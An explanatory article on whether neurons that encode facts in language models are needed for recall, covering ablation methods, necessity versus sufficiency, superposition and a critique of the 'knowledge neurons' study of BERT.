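# Whether the neurons that store facts are needed for recall in language models

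## How language models recall facts, and what ablation is

A language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Developers train it on large collections of writing, and in the process it learns to complete statements of fact. For example, a competent model gives "Dublin" a high probability after "The capital of Ireland is". The model computes this answer from its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, rather than looking it up in a database. Researchers have spent years trying to find out which weights a particular fact depends on.

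One influential proposal is that facts are stored in individual neurons, small units that respond to a pattern in the input and add something to the model's internal state. The usual test is ablation, which means switching the neuron off, running the prompt again and checking whether the model still gives the correct answer, such as "Dublin". The result is hard to interpret because a neuron can carry information about a fact without the model needing it for recall. There are also several ways to switch a neuron off, and they can give quite different results for the same neuron.

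### From prompt to answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. In "The capital of Ireland is" each word is probably one token, so there are five. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. The model then keeps a running vector for each token position, which is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream.

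Each layer makes two additions. Attention comes first. An attention head at the position of "is" computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, mixes their vectors in those proportions, and adds a transformed version of the mixture to the vector at "is". Information about Ireland has no other way of getting to the last position, where the model has to produce the answer. The second addition comes from the MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also known as the feed-forward layer), which works on each position separately. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update at one position compactly, with h for the residual stream and ℓ for the layer:

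h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

After the last layer, the model compares the vector at "is" with one stored vector for every token in the vocabulary. Each comparison yields a raw score, the logit z, and a function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

p(Dublin) = exp(z_Dublin) / (sum of exp(z) over all tokens)

BERT, the Google model in which researchers first looked for fact neurons, takes in the whole sentence at once and fills a blank anywhere in it, so its attention heads also draw on words after the blank. Its MLPs do the same job as those in models that use only the preceding words.

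Because each layer only adds to the vector, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) can break the logits down into one contribution per attention head and per MLP, leaving aside a normalization step that rescales the vector. This breakdown covers only each component's direct contribution to the answer, but an MLP in layer 3 also changes the input of every layer above it. A neuron there may therefore matter a good deal to the answer "Dublin" even though its own output, compared with the vocabulary, looks nothing like "Dublin".

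### Neurons as keys and values

An MLP multiplies its input x by one matrix, passes each of the resulting numbers through a simple nonlinear function f, and multiplies the outcome by a second matrix. Each of the numbers in the middle is the activation of one neuron. Written neuron by neuron, without constant terms, the computation is a sum:

MLP(x) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ, where aᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

The vector kᵢ determines which inputs the neuron responds to, and the neuron adds vᵢ, scaled by its activation aᵢ, to the residual stream. Both vectors are fixed after training, so only the activation changes from prompt to prompt. Suppose a neuron has activation 3 at "is", and its output vector directly raises the logit of "Dublin" by 0.5 per unit of activation. The neuron then adds 1.5 to that logit. Setting its activation to zero removes the 1.5, along with any effect the vector would have had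 through later layers.

Llama and many other recent models use a gated variant; *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) gives the formula. Each neuron has two input vectors instead of the single kᵢ, and its activation is the product of their two responses, so it can be strongly negative as well as positive. The activation still multiplies one fixed output vector, and the layer's output is still the sum of these products.

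One reason to study single neurons rather than arbitrary combinations of them is that the function f acts on each neuron separately. Ferrando and colleagues explain that this makes individual neurons more likely to mean something on their own. BERT's smaller version has 3,072 neurons in each of its 12 layers, or 36,864 in total. Each neuron has a separate activation at every token position, so an experimenter has to choose where to switch it off. For example, switching off a neuron at "is" doesn't change its activation at "Ireland".

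The idea that such neurons store facts goes back to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020). A key-value memory compares a query with a list of keys and returns a mixture of the values attached to the keys that match. The MLP formula has almost exactly this form, with kᵢ as the key and vᵢ as the value. Others had already noticed the similarity, but Geva and colleagues examined what the memories held.

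They took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text and sampled 160 of its 65,536 neurons. For each neuron, they retrieved the 25 training passages that activated it most and asked graduate students to find patterns that appeared in at least three of them. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. Although the threshold of three was low, the patterns together covered 65 to 80 percent of the passages. Patterns in the lower layers were mostly superficial, such as passages ending in the word "substitutes". Patterns in the higher layers had more to do with meaning, and one neuron in the top layer responded to passages about television shows.

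The results for the value vectors were less clear. Geva and colleagues compared each value vector with the vocabulary and checked whether its top-ranked word was the next word in the passage that activated the neuron most strongly. The words almost never matched in the lower ten layers. In the upper layers the match rate rose to 3.5 percent, which is still a small minority of neurons but thousands of times higher than chance (0.0004 percent). Single neurons also didn't usually determine a layer's output. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 percent of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least 68 percent of cases the layer's top word was not the top word of any one of them. When the layer's top word did match a single neuron's, it was often a very common word such as "the" or "of".

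So the work behind the memory picture already gave some reason to doubt that a single neuron would determine an answer. That work also involved no ablation, and the patterns it found were phrases and topics, not facts like the capital of Ireland. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) studied facts in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, and reported that zeroing a handful of selected "knowledge neurons" in BERT lowered the probability of the right answer. The key-value reading is still in use. For example, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) starts from the same sum over neurons.

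### Measuring whether the model still has the fact

Experimenters write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin). To test whether a model recalls the fact, they use a cloze prompt, a sentence that leaves the object blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is __". The same template works for every country, and rewording it gives paraphrases of the question. Answers of more than one token are harder to score. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, a study of neurons tied to particular people and places, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) score only the first token and accept any of several names for the answer.

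The change in the probability of the right answer can be a very misleading measure of how much a neuron contributes. Suppose a neuron adds 2 to the logit of "Dublin". If the model gives "Dublin" a probability of 70 percent, removing that 2 lowers it to 24 percent. If the probability starts at 99.9 percent, the same removal lowers it only to 99.3 percent, and the neuron looks irrelevant. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) make the same point about increases in *How to use and interpret activation patching*: adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting point.

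Log-odds avoid this. They are log(p / (1 − p)), which equals the logit of "Dublin" minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the other logits. Lowering only the logit of "Dublin" by 2 therefore lowers the log-odds by exactly 2, however confident the model was. Heimersheim and Nanda favor a similar measure, the difference between the logits of the right answer and a chosen wrong one, such as "Dublin" and "Cork", but this difference also rises when only the logit of "Cork" falls.

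Neither measure shows whether the model would still answer correctly, which depends on its top-ranked answer. If an ablation cuts the probability of "Dublin" by 30 percent, from 0.90 to 0.63, "Dublin" still ranks first. But checking only the top answer can hide small effects. When many neurons each contribute a little, removing any one of them may change nothing, or one neuron may look like the only one that matters because removing it happens to change the top answer. Some studies use a looser criterion and check whether the correct answer is among the top five.

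Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a whole text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the tokens that occur, so a perplexity of 20 corresponds to choosing among 20 equally likely tokens at each step. On ordinary text, a jump in perplexity after an ablation suggests general damage to the model. Dai and colleagues also compute perplexity on fact prompts, where a rise means the model has become worse at predicting those facts.

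### What goes in place of the neuron's signal

Every intervention on a neuron in a running model, even one meant to remove it, sets its activation to some number, because the next layer needs a number as input. The table continues the example of a neuron whose activation on the Ireland prompt is 3. All the values are invented.

| Intervention | New activation | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
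| Zero ablation | 0 | a constant |
| Mean ablation | 0.5 | the neuron's average over a set of prompts |
| Resample ablation | 0.2 | the same neuron on another prompt, such as "The capital of France is" |
| Negative ablation | −9 | the original value times a negative number, here −3 |
| Amplification | 6 | the original value times a positive number, here 2 |
| Injection | 3 | a value the experimenter sets, here on a prompt that does not mention Ireland |

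If the neuron's activation is normally 0.5, the later layers have learned to work with that value, so setting it to 0 changes their input in a way that may do more than remove the neuron's contribution. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value for this reason. How much this matters depends on the model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the accuracy lost under zero and mean ablation on tests of grammar. The two losses were almost perfectly correlated (0.988 or higher) in Llama, Mistral and three other models, whose average activations are close to zero. The correlation was 0.541 in the older GPT-2, whose average activations are often further from zero.

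*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that mean ablation removes only what varies across the prompts used to compute the average. If those prompts all ask for capitals, the neuron keeps whatever it contributes to naming a capital city and loses what it contributed about Ireland. This can be what an experimenter wants, but the average may be a value that the neuron never takes. For example, a neuron whose activation is always either 0 or 6 can average 3.

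*The Hydra Effect* (2023) prefers resampling because every value it inserts has occurred naturally. But a natural value from the wrong prompt carries the wrong information, so it may push the model toward "Paris" as well as making it forget "Dublin". Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, measured this effect in Qwen2.5-32B, a model from Alibaba, by giving the same neurons different replacement values on language and reasoning tasks. On language tasks, accuracy fell by 19.6 percentage points when the values came from a prompt with the opposite answer, by 8.5 with zeros and by 6.2 with averages. On physical reasoning, the three figures were 14.9, 3.7 and 1.8, an eightfold difference between the largest and smallest, which is enough to change the conclusion from "needed" to "barely involved".

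*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates two effects of ablation, deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the information that the component carried. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value, either because the model now processes the prompt as if it were a different one or because the value clashes with the rest of the model's state. To keep spoofing low, Li and Janson search for the constant that damages the model's predictions least, and they argue that any loss beyond that level is due to spoofing alone. They tested this in GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to __". For the median component, the loss under the best constant was 11 percent of the loss under zero ablation, 18 percent of that under resampling and 33 percent of that under mean ablation. Most of the loss measured by the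 standard methods therefore came from the replacement value. These percentages may not hold for single neurons, because the components tested were whole attention heads and MLPs, and zeroing one neuron among thousands disturbs a model far less. But the error is still in the same direction, since spoofing makes a component look more necessary than it is.

Resampling only some neurons can also create a combination of activations that no real prompt produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give the example of two neurons whose joint activations stay within a circle of radius 1 on all real prompts. If one prompt gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1), copying the first neuron's value from the first prompt into the second gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle even though each value occurs on a real prompt.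 They consider such a departure harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, and "pernicious" if it activates a pathway that plays no part in normal operation. Telling the two apart is an open problem because, as *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes, nobody knows the true mechanism of a real network to check against.

Negative ablation does more than remove a neuron's contribution. The example neuron normally adds 1.5 to the logit of "Dublin", and multiplying its activation by −3 makes it subtract 4.5 instead. If the model then stops answering "Dublin", the neuron evidently can suppress the answer, but the model might still have answered correctly with the neuron at zero. In the model that Geva and colleagues studied, activations cannot fall below zero, so no prompt could produce an activation of −9. Gated MLPs allow negative activations, so the reversed sign is less unusual there,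 though the size may still be.

Amplification and injection test whether a neuron can cause the model to give an answer. For example, Yona and colleagues replace a person's name with the placeholder "X", set one neuron at that position to a chosen value, and check whether the model recalls facts about the person. If it does, the neuron is sufficient in that setting, but the model may not normally rely on it. Large multipliers (some experiments go up to 15) also push the model further from the states it normally reaches.

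### Scores for edited models

Some experiments change a model's weights instead of temporarily changing an activation. Setting a neuron's output vector to zero is equivalent to zero ablation on every prompt. Other edits try to replace one fact with another, and many researchers have taken their success as evidence that the fact was stored in the edited weights. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe three standard scores for these edits in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* Suppose a researcher edits a model to make Cork the capital of Ireland. Reliability measures whether the model now completes "The capital of Ireland is" with "Cork". Generalization, which they call generality, measures whether it does the same for a paraphrase such as "Ireland's capital city is". Locality measures whether other facts are unchanged, such as Paris being the capital of France.

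An edit that scores well on reliability but badly on generalization has changed the model's response to a particular wording, and is weak evidence of where the fact is stored. Poor locality suggests that the edited neurons also have other functions. Even good scores on all three measures can overstate an edit's success, because the paraphrases used to test generalization are usually simple. Portability is a stricter test of whether the model's answers also reflect the consequences of the edit. If the edit changes Ireland's capital from Dublin to Cork, the model should now name the Lee, not the Liffey, as the river through the capital. Niu and colleagues cite earlier results in which editing methods scored about 90 percent on generalization and about 50 percent on portability.

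## Encoding a fact versus being needed to recall it

A model may still recall Ireland's capital after losing a neuron that carries information about it, either because other neurons support the same answer or because the lost neuron's output never affected the answer. A model can also stop answering "Dublin" after losing a neuron that has nothing to do with Ireland. A small example with invented numbers helps distinguish these cases.

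### Four contributions to one answer

Suppose that only two answers are in play after "The capital of Ireland is": the correct "Dublin" and its rival "Cork". The log-odds of "Dublin" are then simply its logit minus that of "Cork". Neuron A adds 3 to this difference, neuron B adds 3, neuron C subtracts 2, and everything else in the model adds 1:

log-odds = 3 + 3 − 2 + 1 = 5

p(Dublin) = 1 / (1 + exp(−5)) = 0.993

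Zeroing a neuron deletes its term. In the example, the other terms stay the same, but in a real model they may change because later layers receive a different input.

| Neurons removed | Log-odds | Probability of "Dublin" | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5 | 0.993 | Dublin |
| A | 2 | 0.881 | Dublin |
| B | 2 | 0.881 | Dublin |
| A and B | −1 | 0.269 | Cork |
| C | 7 | 0.999 | Dublin |

A and B both support the fact. The model still answers correctly if either one is removed, but not if both are. Removing C makes the answer slightly more certain.

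How important A looks depends on the measure. Removing it always lowers the log-odds of the correct answer by 3. The drop in probability is 0.112 with B in place and 0.612 with B removed, so by that measure A seems more than five times as important once B is gone. Removing A changes the model's top answer only if B is also removed.

Language models do seem to build answers from sums of this kind. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, on prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". Some attention heads raised the scores of words connected with the Colosseum, including "Italy" and "Rome". Other heads and the MLPs raised the scores of many country names, including "Italy" and "Spain", whatever the subject was. "Italy" scored highest because both groups raised it. Most of the mechanisms could not have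 produced the answer alone.

### Five claims and how to test them

A neuron encodes a fact if its activation or its output vector distinguishes that fact from others. Testing this takes no intervention. A researcher records the neuron's activation on several wordings of the Ireland question and on questions about other facts, and compares them. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used a simple index for image networks, where the alternatives are classes of image:

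selectivity = (highest class average − average over the other classes) / (sum of the two)

If neuron A averages 3 on questions about Ireland's capital and 0.2 on everything else, its selectivity is 2.8 / 3.2, or 0.875. A neuron that responds to only one class scores 1, and a neuron that responds equally to all classes scores 0. A neuron with a little information about every class also gets a low score, a limitation that Morcos and colleagues acknowledge.

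A neuron has causal influence on an output if changing the neuron changes the output. Any intervention that shifts the log-odds shows this influence, so A, B and C all influence "Dublin", though C makes it less likely. A neuron can encode something without having much influence. Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, describes a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Small that fires strongly on about 11 percent of tokens and reliably indicates which of two processing modes the layer is in. Zeroing this neuron changes the model's perplexity by less than 0.1 percent.

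Necessity is a stronger claim. A single neuron is necessary for a fact if the model no longer gives the answer when that neuron alone is set to zero. By this standard, none of the three neurons is necessary for "Dublin". Negative ablation can't test necessity, because multiplying A's activation by −3 would make the model answer "Cork", even though it answers correctly with A at zero.

To show that a set is necessary, the researcher has to remove all its members at once. Removing A and B separately, restoring each before the next test, would never reveal that the model depends on the pair. Searching for such sets blindly is impractical, since the neurons of even the smaller BERT form about 680 million pairs and far more groups of three or more. Adding a thousand irrelevant neurons to A and B gives another necessary set, so the informative result is a small set from which nothing can be dropped.

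A neuron is sufficient if switching it back on restores the answer. With A and B both off, the log-odds are −1, and switching on either one raises them to 2 and restores "Dublin". Each neuron is therefore sufficient in that setting, although neither is necessary when the other is working. A would not be sufficient on a prompt where the rest of the model favors "Cork" by 6, because it contributes only 3.

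### Selective units in image networks

Before anyone looked for fact neurons in BERT, Morcos and colleagues measured whether encoding predicts importance. They took networks trained to classify images, computed the selectivity of each unit, set that unit to zero and recorded how much worse the network did. A unit is either a neuron or a feature map, which is one filter's responses across the whole image. In a network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and the drop in performance was 0.095. In a network for small photographs it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Most of that negative relationship came from the early layers, and the later ones showed none. Replacing selectivity with mutual information, which also picks up units that are informative about several classes, gave similar results.

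In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment with a different measure. One of their networks sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place, and one of its units responded to beds. Removing that unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Across the network, a unit's selectivity predicted the loss in overall accuracy poorly, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but it predicted the largest loss in any one class well.

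Both results hold because a unit that matters for only 2 of 365 classes can hardly change an average over all of them. Similarly, losing a single fact would barely change a language model's perplexity on ordinary text. An ablation study of how a model recalls the capital of Ireland therefore has to measure recall of that fact, and use average perplexity only to check for general damage.

Zhou and colleagues also removed units in groups, at each step adding the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a chosen class. Removing five units lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 percentage points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units had almost no effect. Some of this gap was expected because they selected the units for their effect on accuracy. Still, much of the accuracy on a class could depend on a few units, even in a network whose overall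 accuracy held up when any one of them was removed.

It's unclear how well results from image networks apply to factual recall. A network can recognize a bedroom from general visual patterns, but nothing about the word "Ireland" implies "Dublin", so a language model has to memorize the association. Morcos and colleagues trained some networks on shuffled labels, which they could only memorize, and these networks lost accuracy faster as units were removed than networks trained on correct labels. Facts might therefore depend on particular neurons more than image classes do, but this is conjecture because the networks didn't process language.

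A neuron can also be "needed" in the sense that a network couldn't have learned the task without developing it, which ablation can't test. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, trained image networks with a penalty on selective units. They cut average selectivity by a factor of about 20 in one network, and its accuracy fell by only about 2 percent. So a network doesn't have to develop selective units to do the task well. But a network that has developed them may still depend on them, because the rest of it learned to work with those units present. Similarly, a language model could perhaps have learned Ireland's capital without any neuron like A, but this wouldn't show that a model with such a neuron can recall the capital without it.

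### Lesions in brains and in a chip

Neuroscientists met these problems long before, because they also record from neurons and silence them. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* (Slonina, Poole and Bizley, 2022) reviews the evidence on auditory cortex, the part of the brain's surface that processes sound. Recordings suggest that it takes part in nearly every hearing task, but silencing it causes anything from no impairment to severe impairment, depending on the species, the task and the method. In one of the reviewed experiments, researchers silenced two areas of the auditory cortex separately and then together. Only silencing both reproduced the full loss of sound localization that earlier work had attributed to one of them, much as only removing both A and B produces "Cork".

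A brain can also recover while the silenced neurons stay silent. In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation*, Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) silenced an area whose neurons represent a decision as it forms, in one hemisphere of four monkeys. At first the monkeys avoided choosing the side opposite the silenced hemisphere. In most sessions this bias had almost gone after 500 trials, although the area was still inactive. Jeurissen and colleagues conclude that "causation does not imply necessity", meaning that an area can take part in a decision that other areas can also make without it. A language model doesn't learn between ablation trials, because its weights are fixed. But its later layers can respond differently within a single run, so there too, neurons may take part in recall even if ablating them has no effect.

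A harmless lesion does show that the remaining parts are sufficient. *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses*, a paper on inferring the functions of brain regions from patients' symptoms, cites this argument from the neuroscientist Grobstein, who held that lesions can prove a circuit sufficient for a behavior but never necessary. According to the paper, this is too strict, because a stable loss that is the same in every individual can establish necessity. In the example, the model's correct answer without A proves that B and the rest are sufficient, but reveals little about what A does when it is present.

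A lesion with a large effect can also be misread. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) simulated the chip from an early Atari games console and disabled its transistors one at a time. Disabling 1,565 of them had no effect on any of three games, and disabling 1,560 others stopped all three. Some of the rest stopped just one game, because they carried out a small operation, such as adding two bits, that only that game couldn't run without. A researcher who knew nothing about chips might wrongly conclude that a transistor was specialized for Donkey Kong.

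### A neuron that every capital depends on

Language models can contain the equivalent of such a transistor. Suppose the example also has a neuron D, which becomes active when the name of a city is due and raises the logit of every city by 8. D has no information about Ireland, and it doesn't change the gap between "Dublin" and "Cork", since it raises both equally. But a sentence that begins "The capital of Ireland is" can also continue with "a", as in "a port on the Irish Sea". If "Dublin" leads "a" by 7 with D, it trails by 1 without D, and the model writes "a". The probability of "Dublin" among the three candidates falls from 0.992 to 0.268, close to the 0.245 that results from removing A and B.

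By the definition above, D is necessary for recalling the fact. A researcher who recorded only the probability of "Dublin" could easily mistake D for a neuron that stores the fact, while one who compared "Dublin" with "Cork" would miss D altogether. Chughtai and colleagues raise the same problem about an earlier study of sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". The researchers in that study measured the difference between the logits of "Mary" and "John", which shows how the model chooses between the names but not how it comes to expect a name at all.

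The remedy is to test the ablation on other questions. Neurologists use the same logic when they look for a dissociation. *Methods matter*, a primer on silencing and lesion methods, defines this as damage that impairs one function and spares another. Neurologists consider the evidence much stronger if damage elsewhere does the reverse, which is called a double dissociation. In a language model, this would mean that removing one set of neurons stops the model from recalling "Dublin" but not "Paris", while removing another set would do the reverse.

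The table shows how each kind of neuron, or set of neurons, would affect the model's answers to four questions if the model needed it. The Joyce question is included because its answer is also "Dublin".

| What the experimenter removes | Capital of Ireland | Capital of France | Currency of Ireland | City where James Joyce was born |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons for this one fact | lost | kept | kept | kept |
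| Neurons for Ireland | lost | kept | lost | kept |
| Neurons that promote the word "Dublin" | lost | kept | kept | lost |
| Neurons for "a city name is due" | lost | lost | kept | lost |
| Random neurons of equal activity | kept | kept | kept | kept |

Testing only other capitals would separate D from the rest but would not distinguish the first three rows from one another. Questions about other relations for the same country are needed to tell a neuron for the fact from a neuron for the country, and another question with the same answer is needed to tell a neuron for the fact from a neuron for the word.

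Zeroing random neurons as a control guards against a different mistake, treating the harm done by any large disturbance as evidence about a fact. The random neurons must be about as active as the neurons under test. Many neurons in a layer are inactive on any given prompt, and zeroing an inactive neuron changes nothing, so an unmatched random set is too weak a control. The two sets should also be matched on the length of their neurons' output vectors, because a neuron's activation multiplied by that length gives the size of what it adds.

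Testing neurons on other facts can change the conclusion about what they store. When Balogh applied the attribution method behind "knowledge neurons" to the last MLP of GPT-2 Small, eight neurons each ranked in the top 20 for at least 16 of 20 factual prompts. If these neurons stored separate facts, the top 20 would differ from prompt to prompt. Zeroing the top 20 also raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 8.0 percentage points. Balogh concludes that the method confuses influence with storage. The result covers only the last layer of one small model, so it doesn't settle what the neurons in BERT do.

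### Many facts on the same neurons

A neuron may fail these controls and still carry part of a fact. *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 study of small networks, describes how a network can represent more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions. The network represents each feature with a combination of neurons, and these combinations overlap. This is called superposition, and it results in single neurons responding to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, code snippets and proper names.

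Four neurons are enough to show how this could work for facts. There are six ways to choose two neurons from four, so each of six capitals can have a pair of its own:

- Dublin: neurons 1 and 2
- Paris: neurons 1 and 3
- Rome: neurons 1 and 4
- Madrid: neurons 2 and 3
- Lisbon: neurons 2 and 4
- Vienna: neurons 3 and 4

A question about Ireland switches on neurons 1 and 2, and each capital scores one point for every active neuron in its pair. "Dublin" gets 2, "Vienna" gets 0 and the others get 1, so "Dublin" wins. Without neuron 1, "Dublin" drops to 1 and ties with "Madrid" and "Lisbon". "Paris" and "Rome" also lose their lead on their own questions, while the three capitals that don't use neuron 1 are unaffected. The model therefore needs neuron 1 to recall three facts, but neuron 1 doesn't store any of them by itself, because switching it on alone produces a tie between "Dublin", "Paris"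 and "Rome".

The scheme fails when too many neurons are active at once. A prompt that activated the pairs for both Dublin and Vienna would turn on all four neurons, and every capital would score 2. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together, and most facts rarely do. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) adds that a nonlinear activation function can filter out some of the interference, for instance by setting scores below a threshold to zero. Superposition can greatly reduce the number of neurons needed. Twenty neurons allow 15,504 different groups of five, although groups that overlap too much would be hard to tell apart.

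If real models store facts this way, ablating one neuron should weaken many unrelated facts a little, and the whole pattern would be a better target than any single neuron in it. *Toy Models of Superposition* studies small networks trained on artificial data, so it shows that such storage is possible and when it helps, but not how a particular language model stores capitals. Superposition also makes the control on other facts harder to interpret. Ablating neuron 1 damages three capitals and ablating D damages all of them, but an experimenter who tested only Ireland, France and Italy would see no difference.

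### Questions to ask of an ablation experiment

Two experiments on the same fact can disagree because they tested different claims. Four questions bring out most of the differences:

- How did the researchers choose the neurons? Choosing by activity finds neurons that encode the fact, which may have no influence on the answer. Choosing by estimated influence can turn up neurons like D. If the same prompt serves for both selection and testing, some effect is almost guaranteed, so the test should use new wordings.
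- What did they put in place of the neurons' activity? A reversed signal can defeat an answer that would survive plain removal. Even the choice between zero and the average matters: averages did more damage than zeros in one of the image networks that Morcos and colleagues tested, the reverse of what Li and Janson found in GPT-2.
- What did they measure? A fall in probability shows influence, but necessity requires that the answer itself is lost. The choice of rival answers also decides whether a neuron like D shows up at all.
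- What did they compare the result with? A claim about one fact needs other facts, other relations and equally active random neurons. Without them, a lost answer could equally come from a neuron for Ireland, a neuron for cities or general damage to the model.

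## Knowledge neurons in BERT

The term "knowledge neuron" comes from a 2021 study by Dai and colleagues, who searched BERT for the neurons responsible for individual facts. Zeroing these neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 percent on average. From this and several other tests, the researchers concluded that the neurons store the facts. The strength of this evidence depends on how they chose the neurons and what they compared them with.

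Dai and colleagues used the smaller version of BERT and took their prompts from ParaRel, a dataset in which experts wrote several templates for each relation. For the relation between a product and its manufacturer, the templates include "[X] is produced by [Y]" and "[Y] and its product [X]". The researchers kept the 34 relations with at least four templates, which gave them 27,738 facts and 253,448 prompts, or about nine wordings per fact. These figures are from the final 2022 version of the paper. A first version from April 2021 sampled only 50 facts per relation and used slightly different settings, but some of its results help in interpreting the later ones.

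The search for knowledge neurons covered only activations at the position of the blank in each prompt. BERT may also use its neurons at the word "Ireland" to retrieve information about the country, which attention then carries to the blank. The search would miss that retrieval.

### How the method scores a neuron

Dai and colleagues measured each neuron's contribution with integrated gradients, rather than with the simplest method, which is to zero the neuron and see how much the probability of the answer falls. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) designed integrated gradients, in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, to find which parts of an input, such as the pixels of an image, account for a network's output. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) extended the method to neurons inside a network.

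A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as one number changes. The gradient at a neuron's actual activation can be misleading, because the output may have stopped responding by then. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although setting x to 0 would wipe out the whole output. Integrated gradients avoids this by adding up the gradients on the way from a baseline to the actual value. For a neuron with activation w and a baseline of zero, the score is:

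score = w × ∫₀¹ P′(αw) dα

P(v) is the probability of the right answer when the experimenter holds the neuron at v, and P′ is the gradient of P. As α goes from 0 to 1, the activation rises from zero to its normal value. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral with 20 steps:

score ≈ (w / 20) × [P′(w/20) + P′(2w/20) + … + P′(w)]

Sundararajan and colleagues found that between 20 and 300 steps are enough to come within 5 percent of the exact value, so 20 is at the low end. For neuron A in the earlier example, which raises the log-odds of "Dublin" from 2 to 5, the sum is 0.105 and the exact score is 0.112. An error of this size is unlikely to change which neurons score highest.

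The integral also has a much simpler form. Adding up a function's gradient over an interval gives the function's total change over that interval, so:

score = P(w) − P(0)

P(w) is the probability of the answer in the normal model, and P(0) is its probability with this neuron set to zero. As the formula is written, a neuron's score is exactly how much the answer's probability falls when the experimenter zeroes that neuron alone. Sundararajan and colleagues give the general rule that if only one variable differs from the baseline, its score equals the whole change in the output. Comparing a normal run of the model with one where the neuron is switched off would therefore give the same number as the integral, without any approximation error.

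### One neuron or a whole layer

Gradients are useful because one computation gives them for all 3,072 neurons in a layer. But this saves time only if the experimenter scales the whole layer up from zero together. If the experimenter scales up one neuron at a time and keeps the others at their normal values, each neuron needs its own 20 computations.

Dai and colleagues must have scaled a whole layer of neurons at a time, even though their formula describes scaling a single neuron. They report a running time of 13.3 seconds per fact. With nine prompts, scaling each neuron separately would take 9 × 36,864 × 20, or about 6.6 million, gradient computations per fact. That is about half a million per second, far too many for the graphics processors they used. Scaling a layer at a time takes 9 × 12 × 20, or 2,160, which those processors could easily do in the reported time.

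When all the neurons in a layer rise together, their scores add up to how much the answer's probability drops when the whole layer is set to zero. Each neuron's score is its share of that drop, which can differ a lot from the effect of removing that neuron alone. The table shows both for neurons A, B and C from the earlier example, assuming they make up one layer.

| Neuron | Adds to the log-odds | Score when scaled alone | Score when scaled together |
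|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.112 | 0.197 |
| B | 3 | 0.112 | 0.197 |
| C | −2 | −0.006 | −0.131 |

Scaling A and B together gives each more credit because it also includes states in which the other is weak. The gap would be far larger if A and B each added 10. The model would then be almost certain of "Dublin" with either one removed, so scaling each alone would give a score near zero, while scaling them together would still give each about 0.15. A neuron can therefore score high on the computation that Dai and colleagues ran even if removing it has almost no effect.

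In practice, the integrated-gradients scores loosely follow the effects of single neurons. Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, shifted the activations of random neurons up and down by as much as 2 and measured how fast the probability of the right answer changed. In the smaller BERT, this rate correlated at 0.736 with the integrated-gradients score. Some mismatch was expected, because the rate of change near the normal activation is a different quantity from the drop in probability when the neuron is set to zero.

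### From scores to a handful of neurons

For each prompt, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored more than 0.2 times the highest score. If the top neuron scored 0.10, the cutoff was 0.02. Because the cutoff depends on the top score, some neurons pass even on a prompt where no neuron matters much or where BERT can't produce the correct answer.

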